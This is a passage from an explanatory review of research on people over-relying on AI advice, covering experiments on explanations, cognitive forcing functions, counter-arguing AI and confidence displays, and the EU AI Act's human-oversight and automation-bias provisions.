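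The task was also poorly suited to testing pressure, because accuracy was no better than guessing: 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus. People who can't do a task at all will struggle to tell good advice from bad, however much they stand to lose. Pressure might help people who have some skill but aren't using it.

A second experiment, with 76 people, also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. People under pressure now resisted wrong advice less often than people on fixed pay, though the difference was statistically significant only when the stakes were low. The highlighting may have made poor advice look convincing.

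### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations often fail to help people see whether an AI has good reasons for its answer, because checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. For example, if an AI explains its answer about a long text, a reader may have to read the whole text to check the explanation. People then skip the check and accept the answer. On this account, people over-rely on AI because they choose to save effort, and an explanation reduces over-reliance by making the answer easier to check.

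They tested this by asking 340 people to find the one true exit out of four in a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. For half the participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. These participants could therefore check the suggestion by following the path, which is much easier in a large maze than finding the way out.

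Without the highlighted path, people over-relied more as the mazes got harder. The path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide. In an exploratory analysis, accuracy also rose in the largest mazes, so the benefit of rejecting more wrong suggestions outweighed any harm from rejecting right ones.

In other experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how hard the explanation was to use. A written list of turns ("left, up, right") takes more work to use than a highlighted path, and marking the part of the path beyond the wall in blue makes a mistake easier to see. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to check. Another 76 people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes, as the account predicts.

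These explanations always revealed the AI's mistakes, which were easy to spot because anyone can recognise a wall. The flaws in a chatbot's argument for a bad fund are rarely as obvious.

### Explanations that raise trust

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of explanation that is harder to check. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, before and after AI advice. About half saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers had altered some of the AI's data so that its advice was right only half the time.

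Learning that a car's age lowered the estimate, for instance, doesn't help much if you have no idea what such cars cost. Participants who saw the explanations did feel they understood the AI's reasoning somewhat better. Matschak and colleagues then examined how this feeling related to harmful switches, in which someone gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

| Link between feeling that one understands the AI and harmful switches | Coefficient |
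|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible for the outcome | 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better made fewer harmful switches. But people who felt they understood it better also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both of these went with more harmful switches. The increase associated with trust and responsibility outweighed the decrease, so overall, people who felt they understood the AI better made more harmful switches.

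People who felt they understood the AI apparently followed it more whether it was right or wrong. In Matschak and colleagues' totals, the link between this feeling and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to a right one, was 0.174, almost exactly the same as the link with harmful switches. This reading is simpler than their own conclusion that explanations can lower people's guard without helping them to recognise good advice.

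The experiment is also weaker evidence about explanations than the coefficients suggest. The researchers randomly assigned whether people saw explanations, but the links in the table begin with how well people felt they understood the AI. Seeing an explanation correlated at only 0.105 with the number of harmful switches and 0.039 with the number of helpful ones, both small enough to be due to chance. Participants also rated their trust and the AI's responsibility only after the task, so following the AI may have shaped their ratings.

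### How both results could be right

The cost-benefit account can accommodate both findings. If checking always reveals a mistake, it is worth the effort when:

chance that the AI is wrong × loss from a mistake > cost of checking

An explanation can make AI advice easier to check. But if it makes people trust the AI more, they also think a mistake is less likely, and if it makes the AI seem responsible, a mistake may feel less like their own loss.

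| Effect of the explanation | Chance of a mistake, as she sees it | Loss, as she feels it | Expected gain from checking | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20% | £100 | £20 | £30 | No |
| Makes checking easier | 20% | £100 | £20 | £10 | Yes |
| Makes checking easier and raises trust | 8% | £100 | £8 | £10 | No |
| Makes checking easier and shifts responsibility | 20% | £40 | £8 | £10 | No |

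The experiments differed in these respects. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their results by giving the AI no human features, calling its answers "suggestions" and not revealing its accuracy. Their highlighted paths made checking far easier, whereas the list of car features probably made it only slightly easier and left more room for trust to matter.

If the account is right, the most useful explanations give people something they can quickly verify. If the chatbot gives the woman a fund's yearly fee and the page of the fund's document where it appears, she can check the fee in a minute. She couldn't do that with a claim that the fund "balances growth and stability". She still wouldn't know whether the fund suits her, so an explanation can make one part of the advice easy to verify and leave the rest as uncertain as before.

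### Making people think first

Other remedies, which psychologists call *cognitive forcing functions*, try to stop people from accepting advice automatically. Someone might have to wait before seeing the advice, give her own answer first, or respond to an argument for the other side. These steps are meant to help her notice conflicts between her reasoning and the AI's, and look into them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people accept correct advice less often. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so those who can choose their own tools may avoid the ones that help them most.

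Having people answer before they see the advice is the simplest of these measures, and most experiments on AI advice already do it. It doesn't prevent over-reliance. The people judging car prices answered first, yet over the 12 cars they switched from a right answer to a wrong one an average of 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one only 0.6 times, so each lost about 0.4 correct answers on average by following the advice. Answering first could also make people stubborn. The dermatologists tested by Küper and colleagues had already committed to a diagnosis, and they rejected nearly all the advice that would have corrected them. To measure the effect of answering first, researchers would have to compare these people with others who see the advice straight away.

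A delay gives people time to think, but they may not use it. *Raising the Stakes* cites a study in which a delay before the AI's advice reduced people's tendency to give too much weight to what they see first. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, a short pause helped when trust was high. Delays may therefore work better for people who are about to accept advice too readily than for people in general.

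### An AI that argues the other side

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for an AI to help 140 people sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Participants answered, got help from the AI, and answered again. The AI either recommended a category, gave evidence for and against every category, or argued against the person's first answer. It was 90% accurate for some participants and 65% for others, and they knew which. People working alone were about 80% accurate.

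People over-relied on the weaker AI less when it laid out the evidence or argued against them than when it recommended an answer. With the stronger AI, both alternatives led to more under-reliance and lower accuracy than a plain recommendation.

The arithmetic explains why under-reliance mattered more there. The stronger AI was right on 18 of the 20 news items and wrong on two. Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong and as under-reliance if it was right, so:

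share of wrong final answers = 0.9 × under-reliance + 0.1 × over-reliance

A one-point rise in under-reliance therefore cancels out a nine-point fall in over-reliance with the stronger AI, but a fall of less than two points with the weaker one.

The AI that argued against people was also handicapped because it opposed their first answer even when its own answer was the same. People were right about 80% of the time, so it argued against a right answer about that often. Even with the weaker AI, this approach led to significantly lower accuracy than laying out the evidence did. An AI that argued only when it disagreed would raise fewer false doubts, but it would miss cases where it and the person had the same wrong answer.

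These results are tentative because each of the six groups had only a little over 20 people, and the over-reliance rate for the stronger AI depends on just two news items. The definitions also count people as over-reliant if they gave a wrong answer that the AI never suggested.

### More thinking means more work

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support for choosing meals for people with diabetes. Each of the 108 participants answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with one kind of support added. Seeing only the AI's answer did little to help participants tell good advice from bad. They gave up 46% of their own right answers when the AI was wrong and corrected 42% of their wrong answers when it was right.

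One group then got questions from the AI that prompted them to reflect on its suggestion. The questions had the highest *information load* of the six (1.97), a score the researchers calculated for how much people had to take in, and did not detectably improve accuracy. Showing another group the AI's confidence alongside their own had one of the lowest loads (0.60) and improved accuracy.

Confidence levels help people judge when to rely on the AI, with almost no effort, if the levels are higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. But the experiment is weak evidence that they work better than questions. Each group had 18 people, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another doesn't establish a difference between them. The paper also gives conflicting results for visual explanations, so readers should treat its statistics with some caution.

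### Would these measures work for tired people?

Measures that demand effort may fail when people are tired. If checking feels harder in the evening, a list of reflective questions adds to the effort, and the woman may click through them without thinking. Measures that make checking easier look more promising. In the life-support experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, sleepless students checked the aid when they only had to open a few readings. None of the experiments with mazes, news items or diabetes meals compared tired people with rested ones, so this is still a guess.

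Rest and fewer decisions would be more direct remedies. But the two studies of telephone nurses had conflicting results on breaks, and neither assigned breaks at random or measured reliance on AI advice. A proper test would give half of a group of tired workers a break and then show everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

Employers could reduce the number of decisions people make by dividing cases between them and the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues found was usually best for X-rays. But if people get only the hardest cases, each decision may be more tiring, so a trial would have to measure fatigue over the whole day as well as accuracy on each case.

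### What EU law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the law calls *automation bias*.

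The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards companies need are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

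The same regulation softened the Act's duty on AI literacy. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that understanding.

Studies have not shown that awareness alone is enough. The students in the life-support experiment knew that the aid could be wrong, yet nearly half of those who saw its first wrong diagnosis during the day followed it. The experiments on AI lessons and warnings had mixed results. Awareness may help if people also have the time and information to check, so the rest of the rule matters too. The rule sets no limit on how much wrong advice people may accept, and it does not cover under-reliance.

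For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires more than awareness. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each checker accepts 30% of wrong matches and rejects 10% of right ones. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 9% of wrong matches, but at least one will reject 19% of right ones. If the same AI output misleads both checkers, they will both accept more of the wrong matches, possibly nearly 30%. Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how independently the two people judge and how much worse it is to act on a wrong match than to miss a right one.
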